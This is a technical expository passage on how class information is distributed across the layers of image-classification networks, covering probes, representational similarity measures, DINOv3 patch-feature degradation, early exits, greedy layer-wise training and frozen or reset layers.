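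A layer can have too many activations to probe directly. One layer of ResNet-50 has 512 channels on a 28 × 28 grid, or 401,408 activations. A probe for the 1,000 ImageNet classes would need about 400 million weights, many times more than the network itself. Alain and Bengio therefore averaged each channel over all positions, which leaves 512 numbers but discards information about position.

A single-position probe takes one regional feature as input. It can be trained to predict the class of the whole image or, if someone has outlined the objects, the class of whatever the patch shows. For a patch of wall behind a cat, the correct answer is "cat" with image labels and "wall" with patch labels. If the same wall appears equally often behind cats and dogs, a probe trained on image labels can do no better for that patch than assign each class a probability of 50 per cent.

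As in CAM, a probe trained on spatially averaged features can score each position, so it can produce heat maps for low layers too. But its weights are fitted to the average, so a probe trained on single positions may extract more class information from each one.

### What a good score can hide

Probes can classify images well using features from an untrained network. Alain and Bengio probed a small, randomly initialized convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The probe's test error fell from 8 per cent on the raw pixels to 2 per cent at a higher layer, with the largest improvement at the first ReLU. A trained layer's probe score should therefore be compared with the score from the same layer of a random network.

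The probe also needs to be tested on images that neither it nor the network was trained on. A linear classifier with at least as many features as training images can usually fit any labels, including random ones, and the network may have memorised its training images.

Comparisons between layers can mislead if one layer gives the probe more features than another. Alain and Bengio's results for a trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet show how much this matters. The number of channels is constant within each of the network's four stages.

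| Stage | Channels | Probe error after first block | Probe error after last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| 2 | 512 | 87% | 76% |
| 3 | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| 4 | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

Extra features can't explain most of the improvement. The error falls by 26 points within stage 3, where the number of features stays the same, and rises by a point between stages 2 and 3, where the number doubles. Extra features may have contributed to the 10-point drop on entering stage 4.

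### Why higher layers read better but know no more

Each layer computes its output only from the layer below, so the steady fall in error looks odd. Alain and Bengio explain it with the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If the class C determines which images occur, a low layer Y depends only on the image, and a higher layer Z depends only on Y, then

I(C; Z) ≤ I(C; Y)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which the features reduce uncertainty about the class. A whole layer can't hold more class information than the layer below it, but that information becomes easier for a linear classifier to use with depth.

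In the earlier example with red and blue dots, class A has both dots or neither, and class B has exactly one. Suppose a low layer has two units, r and b, which are 1 if their dot is present and 0 otherwise. The next layer has the units u = r + b and v = ReLU(r + b − 1).

| Image | r | b | u | v | u − 2v | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dots | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Red only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | B |
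| Blue only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | B |
| Both dots | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |

The values of r and b together determine the class, so the low layer contains the full bit of class information. But the best linear probe on r and b gives every image a 50 per cent probability for each class, because each dot is equally common in both. The next layer adds no information, but it lets a linear probe separate the classes perfectly using the combination u − 2v.

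A single position, by contrast, can gain class information with depth, because its receptive field may grow from covering one dot to covering both. This doesn't violate the inequality, because the higher position still has no more class information than all the positions beneath it hold jointly.

Li and colleagues claim that low layers contain non-discriminative patterns. A single regional feature may contain no class information, but a whole low layer must contain at least as much as the layers built on it. Calling the layer non-discriminative can therefore only mean that a simple readout fails to extract the class.

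The inequality compares layers at one checkpoint. It does not limit how much information a layer gains or loses between epochs, because the weights change. In a ResNet, it applies to the outputs of whole blocks but not to layers inside a block, because the skip connection carries information around them.

### A grid of layers and epochs

In *The Confusion is Real*, Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 from random weights for 71 epochs on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and fitted a probe at each of four depths every five epochs. They also followed a vision transformer for 1,000 epochs. They trained each probe on 80 per cent of the training images and tested it on the other 20 per cent and on validation images that the network had never seen.

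In the ResNet-50, linear separability rose with training and was higher in higher layers. In the transformer, it rose in every layer at first, then kept rising in the high layers but fell in the low ones. The same rise and fall appeared in versions with 4, 8 and 12 layers and on Tiny ImageNet.

The fall in the transformer's low layers is probably real, because comparing a layer with itself at different epochs removes the problem of unequal dimensions. Class information in those layers became harder to read while the network as a whole improved. The 2023 study of class-selective neurons found a similar rise and fall in low and middle layers, but in single units and within the first few epochs. Apparently, a low layer can become more discriminative for a time before its features change to ones that the high layers use in other ways.

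Fröhlich and colleagues also trained probes to predict the class the network assigned to each image instead of the true label. These probes show how the network uses its features and which classes it confuses. After one epoch, when its accuracy was 3 per cent, the ResNet-50 assigned many images to a few classes, such as "computer keyboard" and "sea". Changing only the order of the training images changed which classes these were. The network already confused natural things mostly with other natural things, and artificial things with other artificial things, though the unequal sizes of the two groups partly explain this.

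In low layers, the probes often misclassified flatfish images as "man", but not the reverse. Many of the flatfish photographs show an angler holding up the catch. The angler's face or body is evidence for "man", and the low-layer features apparently don't provide enough evidence for "flatfish" to outweigh it.

*The Tunnel Effect* (2023) reports that in sufficiently large networks, the lower layers build linearly separable features and the higher layers mainly compress them, so separability doesn't always keep increasing up to the final layer. The compression makes the network perform worse on images unlike its training set. This division between layers is present from early in training.

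Features can also become less separable before training uses any labels. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers* (2023) measured separability after each epoch and found that most hidden layers became more separable than the raw data within a few epochs. But when an older method trained the layers one at a time without labels, they became less separable than the raw data. The paper interprets their features as useful but not yet helpful for separating classes. That would be a non-discriminative stage before a discriminative one, but it occurred in a separate round of training without labels, so networks trained on labels from the start may not pass through it.

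### The layer at which an image's class settles

Average probe accuracy hides large differences between images. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) measures how many layers a trained network needs for each image before its answer is effectively fixed. It uses a nearest-neighbour probe rather than a linear one. At each layer, the probe finds the 30 training images with the most similar features and predicts their most common class. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which the probe's prediction matches the network's final answer at every layer up to the output.

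For example, if the network classifies a picture as "cat" and the votes from the input upwards are dog, cat, dog, cat, cat, cat, the prediction depth is 3, counting the input as layer 0. The first vote for "cat" doesn't count because the next layer's vote is "dog". Prediction depth is based on the network's prediction, not the true class, so a confidently misclassified image can have a small depth.

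Baldock and colleagues trained VGG-16, ResNet-18 and a network without convolutions on four datasets of small images. Prediction depth was small for typical examples of a class and large for mislabelled or confusing images. Each image's depth agreed well between training runs and between architectures, especially the two convolutional ones. Later work uses prediction depth to detect spurious cues.

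The network's predictions also tended to settle in earlier epochs for images with small prediction depths. Baldock and colleagues found that prediction depth correlated with the training step after which the network's prediction for an image never changed again. They also trained a network with random labels on 40 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images. In early epochs, the network assigned many of these images to their original class, and only later learned the false label. In the finished network, the votes for these images similarly shifted from the original class in lower layers to the false label in higher layers.

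The striking resemblance between depth and training time is a correlation across images, and does not show how the prediction depth of a single image changes during training. An image that a finished network recognises in layer 3 may have needed layer 10 at an earlier checkpoint. Testing this would require recalculating the prediction depth at every checkpoint.

Class information can also become harder to read in higher layers. Baldock and colleagues selected 100 CIFAR-10 images for which the network needed many layers when it had not trained on the image but few when it had. The finished network classified 25 per cent of them correctly, while the vote in layer 4 was right for 98 per cent. The selection favours the vote, since needing many layers for a new image means that the votes in lower layers differed from the final answer. Even so, layer 4 contained readable evidence for the true class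 that the higher layers overrode.

The training method also affects how far down in the network the class becomes readable. On part of CIFAR-10, Baldock and colleagues used a very small learning rate, updates computed from all the images at once, and a loss that produces no further updates from an image once the right class has the top score. Votes in this network were only slightly more accurate than in an untrained one, and the training images grouped by class only in the highest layers. A network can thus fit its training images with hardly any readable class information in its lower layers. Because the loss and optimiser changed together, the experiment can't show which mattered.

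Nearest-neighbour probes can miss class information in channels with small values, because the distance between two images depends mostly on the channels with large values. A linear probe can compensate by giving the small-valued channels large weights. Baldock and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which the two kinds of probe reached similar accuracy, so this difference may matter little in practice.

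### Which layers settle first

A layer may stop changing long before its class information is easy to read. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, measured when this happens by comparing each layer during training with its final state. A direct comparison of units would fail if two units had merely swapped roles, so they compare whole sets of directions in three steps:

1. Record every unit's responses to the same images, and keep the directions that account for 99 per cent of the variation.
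2. Find the linear combinations of the two sets of directions that correlate best with each other.
3. Average the resulting correlations. A value of 1 means that each set is a linear transformation of the other.

Raghu and colleagues found that the layers of a convolutional network and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 converged roughly from the bottom up, except for the very top ones. When they stopped updating each layer partway through training, starting with the lowest, accuracy on new images improved slightly, so the later updates to the low layers were unnecessary in these networks.

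In an ImageNet ResNet, sensitivity to a class was measured by how strongly each layer correlated with that class's score. Sensitivity to "firetruck" appeared in lower layers than sensitivity to dog breeds, and breeds that look alike had nearly identical correlations across the layers.

A plain average can understate how close a layer is to its final state. If one direction carries 90 per cent of a layer's variation and correlates at 0.99 with its final state, while nine faint directions correlate at 0.2, the plain average is 0.28, although the layer has almost settled. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, therefore weighted the directions to separate signal from noise. Weighting each direction by its share of the variation gives 0.91 in this example.

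Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, it makes a table of how similar the features of every pair of images are, centres the table, and compares the two tables K and L:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖)

The brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The result is 1 if the similarities between images in one network are proportional to those in the other.

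Kornblith and colleagues found a CKA slightly above 0.8 between the first layers of a trained and an untrained network. This makes it harder to tell which layers converge first, because a first layer that starts at 0.8 is already close to its final state. Suppose the first layer starts at 0.8 and a high layer at 0.2, and both complete half of their change by epoch 10. The first layer will be at 0.9 and the high layer at 0.6, so the first layer will look far ahead although both have made equal progress. Among language models, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found greater similarity between different untrained models (0.86) than between trained ones (0.61), so a high CKA may reflect the architecture more than learning.

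Sharon and Dar (2024), in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, followed networks for 4,000 epochs and compared each layer with itself at many pairs of epochs. The layers of a vision transformer changed in step with one another, while those of a ResNet-18 did not. The ResNet's first layer moved back towards its initial random state once the network fitted its training images perfectly. This happened with the optimiser Adam but not with plain gradient descent.

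They also trained a separate probe at each of these epochs and measured how often pairs of probes agreed on a large set of test points. By this measure, the first layer changed considerably more than it did by CKA. Small changes in a low layer can therefore affect which class a probe predicts, even when the overall pattern of similarities stays almost the same.

Researchers don't agree on why low layers settle first in some cases. *Which Layer is Learning Faster?* attributes it to flatter minima in the loss, which make the gradients for low layers more stable. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) points out that low layers might instead stop because the gradients reaching them fade as the loss falls. A similarity curve looks the same whether the low layers have found good features, as the first explanation implies, or have merely stopped receiving corrections, as the second implies.

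### Patches that get worse as the image score improves

Position matters most in a result from *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), which trained vision transformers without class labels. The largest had 7 billion weights. A vision transformer keeps one vector for each image patch and one extra vector, the CLS token, for the whole image. In each layer, every vector takes in a weighted mixture of the others, so a patch's vector can receive information from the entire image even in low layers.

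The training uses two main losses. The DINO loss makes the CLS token's output similar across different crops of the same photograph, and the iBOT loss makes the network predict the features of hidden patches. The targets for both losses come from a teacher network, whose weights are a running average of the trained network's earlier weights.

Siméoni and colleagues trained one linear probe to predict ImageNet classes from the CLS token and another to predict the outlined objects in PASCAL VOC from the patch vectors. The image-level probe improved throughout training, but the patch-level probe got worse after about 200,000 iterations. In the largest network, it fell below its level in early training. At 200,000 iterations, the patches most similar to a chosen patch formed a smooth, compact area. By 600,000, many irrelevant patches were also similar to it.

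They propose that this happens because the image-level objective comes to dominate. The patch vectors gradually became more similar to the CLS token, so they carried less information about their own location and more about the whole image. Earlier work had traced bad patch features to a few vectors of abnormal length, but the lengths stayed stable here.

This kind of decline does not necessarily mean that a patch has lost class information. If a wall patch's representation picks up the information that the image shows a cat, a probe that predicts the image's class will do better on that patch, while a probe that predicts what the patch itself shows will do worse.

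### Anchoring the patches to an earlier checkpoint

The remedy, called Gram anchoring, goes back to a checkpoint from before the decline. It adds a loss that compares the similarities between patches:

L = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

Each row of X_S is the vector for one patch from the network in training, scaled to length 1, and X_G holds the corresponding vectors from the earlier checkpoint. The products are tables of the cosine between every two patches. If a patch on a cat's head and one on the wall had a cosine of 0.1 at the earlier checkpoint and have 0.6 now, the pair adds 2 · 0.5² = 0.5 to the loss, since it occurs twice in the table. The vectors can still change without adding to the loss if their cosines stay the same, for example by all rotating together.

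Siméoni and colleagues added this loss after a million iterations, and patch-level results improved within the next 10,000. On the scene segmentation dataset ADE20k, mIoU rose from 50.3 to 53.6. It reached 55.7 when the earlier checkpoint used as a reference processed the images at twice the resolution. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, going from 88.2 to 88.0 per cent. A reference checkpoint from 100,000 iterations worked about as well as one from 200,000, but one from a million was worse.

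Good patch features are therefore compatible with good image features, at least in this network. The experiment is weaker evidence about the cause, because a loss that restores the old similarities should help no matter what degraded them.

### Competing explanations since DINOv3

Other work has found the decline in other label-free methods but explains it differently. *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning* (2025) observed it even when training and testing used the same dataset. The paper attributes the decline in MoCo v3 to patch features collapsing into too few dimensions, and reports that classes became less separable in DINO.

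Su (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, points to "semantic diffusion" as the cause, in which information about the whole image spreads to patches whose own content doesn't support it. As a remedy, Su replaces the softmax in the attention layers with a function that can set weights to exactly zero, so that a patch can receive no information from most of the others. Su also found that features from low layers matched the foreground better than those from high layers but gave worse patch-level results, so locality alone is evidently not enough to make a patch feature useful.

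*CODI* (2026) notes that the CLS token attends mostly to a few patches, which cover similar discriminative regions across images. Outlining objects, however, requires good features throughout the image.

Gram anchoring has had mixed results elsewhere. *HERO* (2026) applied it to a network for tissue images, using a reference checkpoint from step 200,000, before the quality of the patch features began to decline. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested it on two smaller transformers, using a reference checkpoint from DINO. In the smaller of the two, anchoring made it easier to match the same spot across two views of a scene but had little consistent effect on how well a probe could recover local appearance. In the larger, probes recovered appearance better in the high layers, but matching did not improve consistently.

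### What carries over to classifiers

The DINOv3 result shows that patch features can deteriorate while image-level features improve, even when training uses no class labels. It is less clear whether this also happens in ordinary classifiers. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) also reports faulty patch features in transformers trained with class labels or captions. It attributes them to training that ties only the CLS token to the label, which lets background patches match it too. But faults in a finished network don't establish that its patches were better at an earlier checkpoint.

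A convolutional classifier that averages its regional features has no CLS token, and its loss acts on the patches directly. A wall patch can still lower that loss by supporting "cat" if its receptive field reaches the cat. Luo and colleagues found that effective receptive fields grow during training, so information about the object could spread a limited distance into its surroundings here too.

Two probes on the same frozen regional features could show whether wall patches gain class information during training or lose readable information. One probe would be trained on image labels and the other on outlined objects, at every checkpoint from epoch zero until well after accuracy levels off. If the image-label probe improved on wall patches while the object probe got worse, class information would have spread to those patches. If both probes got worse, the patches would have lost readable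 information of both kinds.

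## Experiments that force low layers to discriminate or stop them learning

Li and colleagues observed non-discriminative features in low layers without altering those layers, but other researchers have intervened in them. Some gave low layers their own classification task, which pushes them to separate the classes sooner. If high layers need general features from low layers, this should reduce accuracy at the top layer. Others kept low-layer filters at their random starting values, or restored those values after training, to test whether low layers need to learn at all. Much of this work aimed to save memory or computing time and produced evidence about low-layer features only as a by-product.

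### A second classifier lower down

A linear probe is trained on a layer's output without changing the layer. If the gradient of the probe's loss also flows down into the network, the probe becomes an intermediate classifier, and training adjusts the layers beneath it to reduce both its loss and the network's final loss. Engineers add these classifiers, called early exits, so that a network can stop computing once it has a confident prediction for an easy image. "Early" here means low in the network.

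Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, measured how adding an intermediate classifier affects the accuracy of the final one. They attached the intermediate classifier at one of six evenly spaced places in a ResNet and trained the network on CIFAR-100, weighting both losses equally. The final classifier's accuracy fell by up to 7 per cent relative to a network without the intermediate classifier, and it fell more when the intermediate classifier was attached to a lower layer.

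The two losses can pull the same weight in opposite directions. Suppose that raising one low-layer weight reduces the intermediate loss at a rate of 0.5 and increases the final loss at a rate of 0.3. If the two losses count equally, their sum falls at a rate of 0.2, so training raises the weight even though this increases the final loss. Huang and colleagues suggest that the low layers consequently lose information that the high layers would have used to build better features.

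A DenseNet suffered much less, and its final accuracy depended little on where the intermediate classifier sat. Each layer in a DenseNet receives the outputs of all the layers below it, so later layers can still use features that an intermediate layer discards. Since the low layers of both networks had a classification task, the comparison suggests that the harm comes from losing other features to make room for discriminative ones, rather than from the discriminative features themselves.

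Intermediate classifiers at low layers were also inaccurate. As depth increased in the ResNet, their accuracy jumped just after the pooling layers, where each position begins to cover more of the image. Huang and colleagues therefore designed MSDNet, a network that keeps both fine and coarse feature maps at every layer. Its classifiers use only the coarse maps, and dense connections carry the fine maps to higher layers.

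More recent papers still report this conflict. *Confidence-gated training for efficient early-exit neural networks* (2025) describes its effect on low layers, which mainly prepare features for high classifiers and so predict poorly themselves. Judging by the figures in *ADC-RANet* (2026), the conflict lowers accuracy by around a point or less in RANet, a network that starts with coarse feature maps and moves on to finer ones. A low-resolution classifier reached 68.3 per cent when trained with only the low-resolution part of the network, but 67.5 per cent when all the classifiers trained together. Reserving some features for individual classifiers raised the first classifier's accuracy from 67.4 to 68.6 per cent and lowered the last one's from 74.29 to 74.09 per cent.

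There are two simple ways to limit it. *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (2026) describes training with a weighted sum of the losses, in which a smaller weight on the intermediate losses favours the final one. The other way is to train the main network first, freeze it, and then fit the intermediate classifiers. This protects the final classifier completely, but it turns the intermediate classifiers back into probes.

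### One layer at a time

When a network has an intermediate classifier, its low layers are trained for both that classifier and the final one. Greedy layer-wise training instead trains the low layers only on a local task. It trains the first layer together with a small classifier, freezes the layer, discards the classifier, and trains the second layer on the first one's output in the same way. Layers added later therefore never change the ones below them, whereas in ordinary end-to-end training the loss at the top adjusts every layer.

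Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018), in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, built eight-layer networks this way and varied the local classifier. With a linear classifier on spatially averaged features, the finished network classified 58.1 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 56.5 per cent for AlexNet, which was trained end to end. Accuracy rose to 65.7 per cent with one extra convolutional layer between the trained layer and the linear classifier, and to 69.7 per cent with two.

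The last local classifier stays in the finished network, so some of this improvement may come from its additional layers. A comparison on VGG-11 avoids this problem by using the same final architecture for both methods. Layer-wise training with two extra layers reached 67.6 per cent accuracy, and end-to-end training reached 67.9. Reaching that level of accuracy therefore does not require training all layers jointly, although deeper networks trained end to end do better (78.3 per cent for a ResNet-152).

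To see why the extra layers help, Belilovsky and colleagues fitted linear probes to small five-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10. With a linear local classifier, probe accuracy rose quickly in the lowest layers but soon levelled off. With extra layers in the local classifier, it rose more slowly at first but ended higher. A layer trained with a linear classifier has to make the classes linearly separable immediately. If two more convolutional layers sit above it during training, it only has to produce features from which they can separate the classes, so it can keep edges or textures that don't favour any class on their own.

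The lowest layer can also become only so discriminative. In the ImageNet network with linear local classifiers, the first layer's classifier had the right class among its top five predictions for about 23 per cent of the images, even though that layer was trained only to classify. At the eighth layer, the figure was about 80 per cent. Each position in the first layer covers just 6 × 6 pixels, and few patches of that size give much evidence of whether a photograph shows a terrier or a spaniel. In networks with small filters, no special effect of training is therefore needed to explain why low-layer features are weak evidence for a class.

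### What a greedy low layer discards

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, looked more directly for the cause of the damage. They divided a ResNet-32 into modules of equal depth and gave each module its own linear classifier, with no gradient passing between modules. On CIFAR-10, the error at the network's output rose from 7.4 per cent with end-to-end training to 24.6 per cent with 16 modules.

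Linear probes showed the same pattern as in Belilovsky and colleagues' networks. The first modules produced far more discriminative features than the same layers did after end-to-end training. Later modules improved little on these features, and in the later layers the end-to-end network's features were more discriminative.

Wang and colleagues then estimated what information each layer had kept. They trained one network to reconstruct the image from a layer's features and another, a small convolutional network, to predict the class from them. In the end-to-end network, reconstruction gradually worsened with depth, while the class remained equally predictable throughout. In the greedy network, both reconstruction quality and class predictability dropped within the first few modules. These estimates measure what another network can recover, so information that appears lost may still be present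 but very hard to extract, which may make it nearly useless to the layers above.

The earlier example of red and blue dots shows how a local task can do this. Images of class A have both dots or neither, and images of class B have exactly one. Suppose that, independently of the dots, a green border appears in 90 per cent of A images and 10 per cent of B images. Suppose also that a low layer has only two channels and that its receptive fields are too small to cover both dots.

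| What the low layer keeps | Best accuracy of a linear classifier there | Best accuracy possible higher up |
|---|---|---|
| Border and red dot | 90% | 90% |
| Red dot and blue dot | 75% | 100% |

With the dots alone, a linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right, for instance by choosing A only when both dots are present. But training minimises cross-entropy loss, and the linear fit to the dots with the lowest loss gives a probability of 50 per cent for every image. Only the border lowers the local loss, so local training selects it, although a perfect classifier needs both dot channels. By the data-processing inequality, no higher layer can then recover the missing dot.

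Wang and colleagues' remedy, which they call InfoPro, adds a reconstruction task to each local module except the last:

λ₁ · (error in reconstructing the image) + λ₂ · (classification loss)

The first term penalises a module for discarding any information about the image, and the second favours information about the class. The table of errors also includes decoupled greedy learning, a later method by Belilovsky and others. In this comparison it uses the same local classifier as InfoPro, with one convolutional and two fully connected layers, but no reconstruction term.

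| Error on CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 2 modules | 4 modules | 8 modules | 16 modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear local classifiers | 10.3% | 16.1% | 21.2% | 24.6% |
| Larger local classifiers | 8.7% | 11.5% | 14.2% | 16.2% |
| Larger classifiers and reconstruction | 8.1% | 8.6% | 11.4% | 14.2% |

With 16 modules, the larger classifier lowers the error by 8.4 points, and adding reconstruction lowers it by another 2.0. With four modules, the reductions are 4.6 and 2.8 points. Much of the extra error therefore came from requiring the classes to be *linearly* separable so low in the network. A variant of InfoPro that compares pairs of images instead of classifying them had an even lower error, 12.8 per cent with 16 modules.

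Wang and colleagues varied the weights λ₁ and λ₂ separately for the first and third modules of a four-module network. Final accuracy was highest when the first module, which contains the lowest layers, had only a small weight on classification, while a larger weight helped in the third.

With only two modules, the loss of accuracy disappeared. On ImageNet, a ResNet-101 trained with InfoPro had an error of 21.9 per cent, against 22.0 for end-to-end training, and used about 39 per cent less memory. But each module is dozens of layers deep, so its lowest layers are still far from any classifier. The result therefore provides little evidence about the effect of forcing the very lowest layers to discriminate.

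### Class labels or isolation

Greedy training gives low layers a class-related task, but it also cuts them off from corrections that reflect what the high layers could use. The harm may come from losing those corrections alone.

*Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (Mansur and Zylberberg, 2026) provides a useful comparison because its networks trained without labels. Mansur and Zylberberg trained networks of four and eight convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, either greedily or end to end, and tested them with a nearest-neighbour probe. The Barlow Twins loss they used makes a network's output similar for two altered versions of the same photograph while keeping the components of that output from duplicating each other.

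In narrow networks, greedy training was clearly worse than end-to-end training even though no layer was trained to separate classes, so isolating layers is harmful even without labels. The gap closed as the networks became wider. Making the four-layer network 32 times wider raised greedy accuracy by 14.8 points and end-to-end accuracy by 8.0, and greedy training was then more accurate in all three runs.

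Part of that reversal came from a decline in the end-to-end network's accuracy during training. In one run at the greatest width, it peaked at 77.4 per cent at epoch 260 and ended at 75.4, while the greedy network reached 78.3 and stayed near it. In the widest eight-layer networks, end-to-end training still gave the higher peak accuracy. Mansur and Zylberberg had tuned the settings for end-to-end training, which makes the greedy result more impressive.

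The effect of width fits Wang and colleagues' explanation. A layer with thousands of channels can keep features that don't reduce its local loss as well as those that do, much as a third channel in the dots example would leave room for the border and both dots. But these experiments did not measure how much information each layer retained, and they don't show that width would solve the problem for a low layer trained with class labels.

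Isolation might also do harm in another way. In the Forward-Forward algorithm, every layer learns to give positive examples a high score and negative ones a low score, and all layers learn at the same time. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, argue that each layer therefore has to learn from shifting inputs, because the layer below keeps changing its output regardless of the effect on the layer above. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the features of different images become more alike with depth, which leaves the high layers less to distinguish the images by. The convergence result holds only near the starting weights, and it gives an upper limit on the leftover error but doesn't show that the error must occur.

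A moving target can't explain all of the loss of accuracy. Belilovsky and colleagues froze each layer before training the next, so the targets were fixed, and a linear local classifier still gave worse results than a larger one. In Wang and colleagues' tests of InfoPro on a ResNet-110, removing the moving target slightly increased the error. With two modules, the error was 6.4 per cent when they trained simultaneously and 7.3 per cent when the lower module finished training before the upper one started.

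Reports differ on how much accuracy is lost with local training. *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation* (2024) confirmed that several local losses give lower accuracy than end-to-end training, including losses that compare images of the same class instead of predicting the class. Its title attributes the behaviour of end-to-end training to layers taking on different roles, which purely local losses give them little reason to do. *MAN++* (2025) reports that its method of supervised local learning matches end-to-end training, and that earlier methods, including InfoPro, left a noticeable gap. If this result holds up, blocks trained separately with class supervision can reach the accuracy of end-to-end training, but only with additions designed to protect the blocks above.

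### Spatial filters that never learn

The opposite intervention keeps class information out of the filters by never training them. In *The Power of Linear Combinations*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2023) froze the spatial filters (those larger than one pixel) in every layer at their random initial values. They trained everything else, including the pointwise convolutions, which mix the channels at each position separately.

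The damage depended on the architecture. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 lost 35 points of accuracy, but ResNet-50 and five other networks lost only 3 to 8. In the networks that lost less accuracy, a pointwise convolution follows the spatial one, and Gavrikov and Keuper show that such a pair can create new filters from random ones.

Two random filters that each cover two neighbouring pixels might have weights (1, 2) and (3, 1). Neither detects an edge, but −0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second gives (1, −1), which responds to a difference in brightness between the two pixels. A network that learns the multipliers −0.8 and 0.6 can therefore detect edges without changing either filter.

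To test this explanation, they added a pointwise convolution directly after each spatial convolution in a ResNet-18d, a close relative of ResNet-18, and increased the number of random filters that the pointwise convolution could combine. The original network had an accuracy of 72.6 per cent with learned filters.

| Random filters per original filter | Accuracy on ImageNet, spatial filters frozen |
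|---|---|
| Original network, no added mixing | 37.9% |
| 1 | 61.3% |
| 8 | 71.3% |
| 64 | 72.5% |

The layer as a whole has learned a great deal in the bottom row, so that result doesn't show that low layers can go without learning. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights per input channel. If a layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs has at least nine random filters for each original one, combinations of them can in principle produce any filter. Freezing the random filters then changes how training reaches a filter, but hardly limits which filters it can reach. The top row is the more severe test, and the loss there is large.

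With 128 random filters per original one, the frozen network reached 91.9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly above the ordinary network's 91.6. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that freezing the filters reduces overfitting. With larger filters, the frozen network did worse than the ordinary one, because learned 9 × 9 filters concentrate their weights near the centre, while combinations of random filters stay spread out. Adding more combinations gradually closed this gap too.

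Filters chosen for their shape need far less mixing. *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-Defined Filters* (2024) used 16 hand-picked filters throughout a network and found that edge filters outperform random ones. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) trained a ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, in which each spatial filter processes only one channel, for 300 epochs on ImageNet. Accuracy was 82.7 per cent with eight frozen filters proposed by Babaiee and colleagues, 82.5 per cent with eight idealised versions derived from a mathematical theory of receptive fields, and 82.8 per cent when all filters could learn.

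Eight spatial filters shared by a thousand classes can't be specific to any of them, so the network must distinguish terriers from spaniels by how it combines the filters' responses over successive layers. General spatial filters are therefore enough to reach modern accuracy, and they don't have to be learned.

### Resetting layers after training

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) trained networks normally and then undid the learning in one layer at a time. They either restored the layer's own starting weights (re-initialisation) or drew new random ones (re-randomisation), then tested the network without further training.

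In a network with three hidden layers trained on MNIST digits, resetting the first layer to its starting weights badly damaged accuracy, while resetting the layers above it had little effect. Giving any layer new random weights reduced accuracy to chance. The higher layers therefore hardly needed to learn, but the rest of the network had come to rely on their particular starting weights. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, low layers were similarly sensitive to resetting and high layers were robust.

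Zhang, Bengio and Singer measured how far each layer's weights moved during training and found no obvious link between that distance and the layer's sensitivity.

ResNets don't fit this pattern, because their sensitive layers are spread over the whole depth, often at the start of a stage, where the feature map changes size. Most other blocks can even be given fresh random weights without much harm, probably because a skip connection carries the signal past them. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) cites work showing robust and critical layers in transformers and several other architectures, and studies them further in a simple MNIST-type network.

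If a trained network fails when a low layer is reset, that is weak evidence that the layer *had* to learn. The high layers were trained on that layer's output, so they may fail because the output changed. They might have worked well with random weights below them if those weights had been there from the start.

Freezing layers before training avoids this objection. Zhang, Bengio and Singer froze every block of a ResNet except the first in each stage, and in another test removed those blocks. The table shows error rates on ImageNet, which are high partly because these networks were trained without batch normalisation, a common aid to training.

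| Network | All blocks trained | One block reset afterwards (average) | Blocks frozen from the start | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.7% | 38.5% | 44.4% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 32.8% | 33.8% | 36.0% | 41.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 31.7% | 32.4% | 35.8% | 41.5% |

The last column is constant because the three networks differ only in the blocks that were removed. A ResNet-152 with 46 of its 50 blocks frozen at random weights loses just 4 points, and it does almost 6 points better than a network without those blocks. But the ResNet-50 does worse with the random blocks than without them. Untrained layers can evidently help trained ones, but not reliably.

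Re-initialising all the high layers of an MNIST network at once ruined its performance, although the network tolerated resetting any one of them alone. Resetting every other layer did much less damage. Testing layers one at a time therefore understates what they contribute as a group, as it does for units that jointly detect cats' ears.

### General is not the same as untrained

A low layer seems to help when it keeps the information in the image and arranges it in a form that the next layers can use. Even eight well-chosen filters can do this if the network learns how to mix them. A random low layer favours no class in particular and, if it is wide enough, keeps most of the information, so it would be close to ideal if high layers needed only general features from below. The 35-point loss in ResNet-18 is evidence that they need more, though it comes from freezing filters at every depth,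 not just in the low layers.

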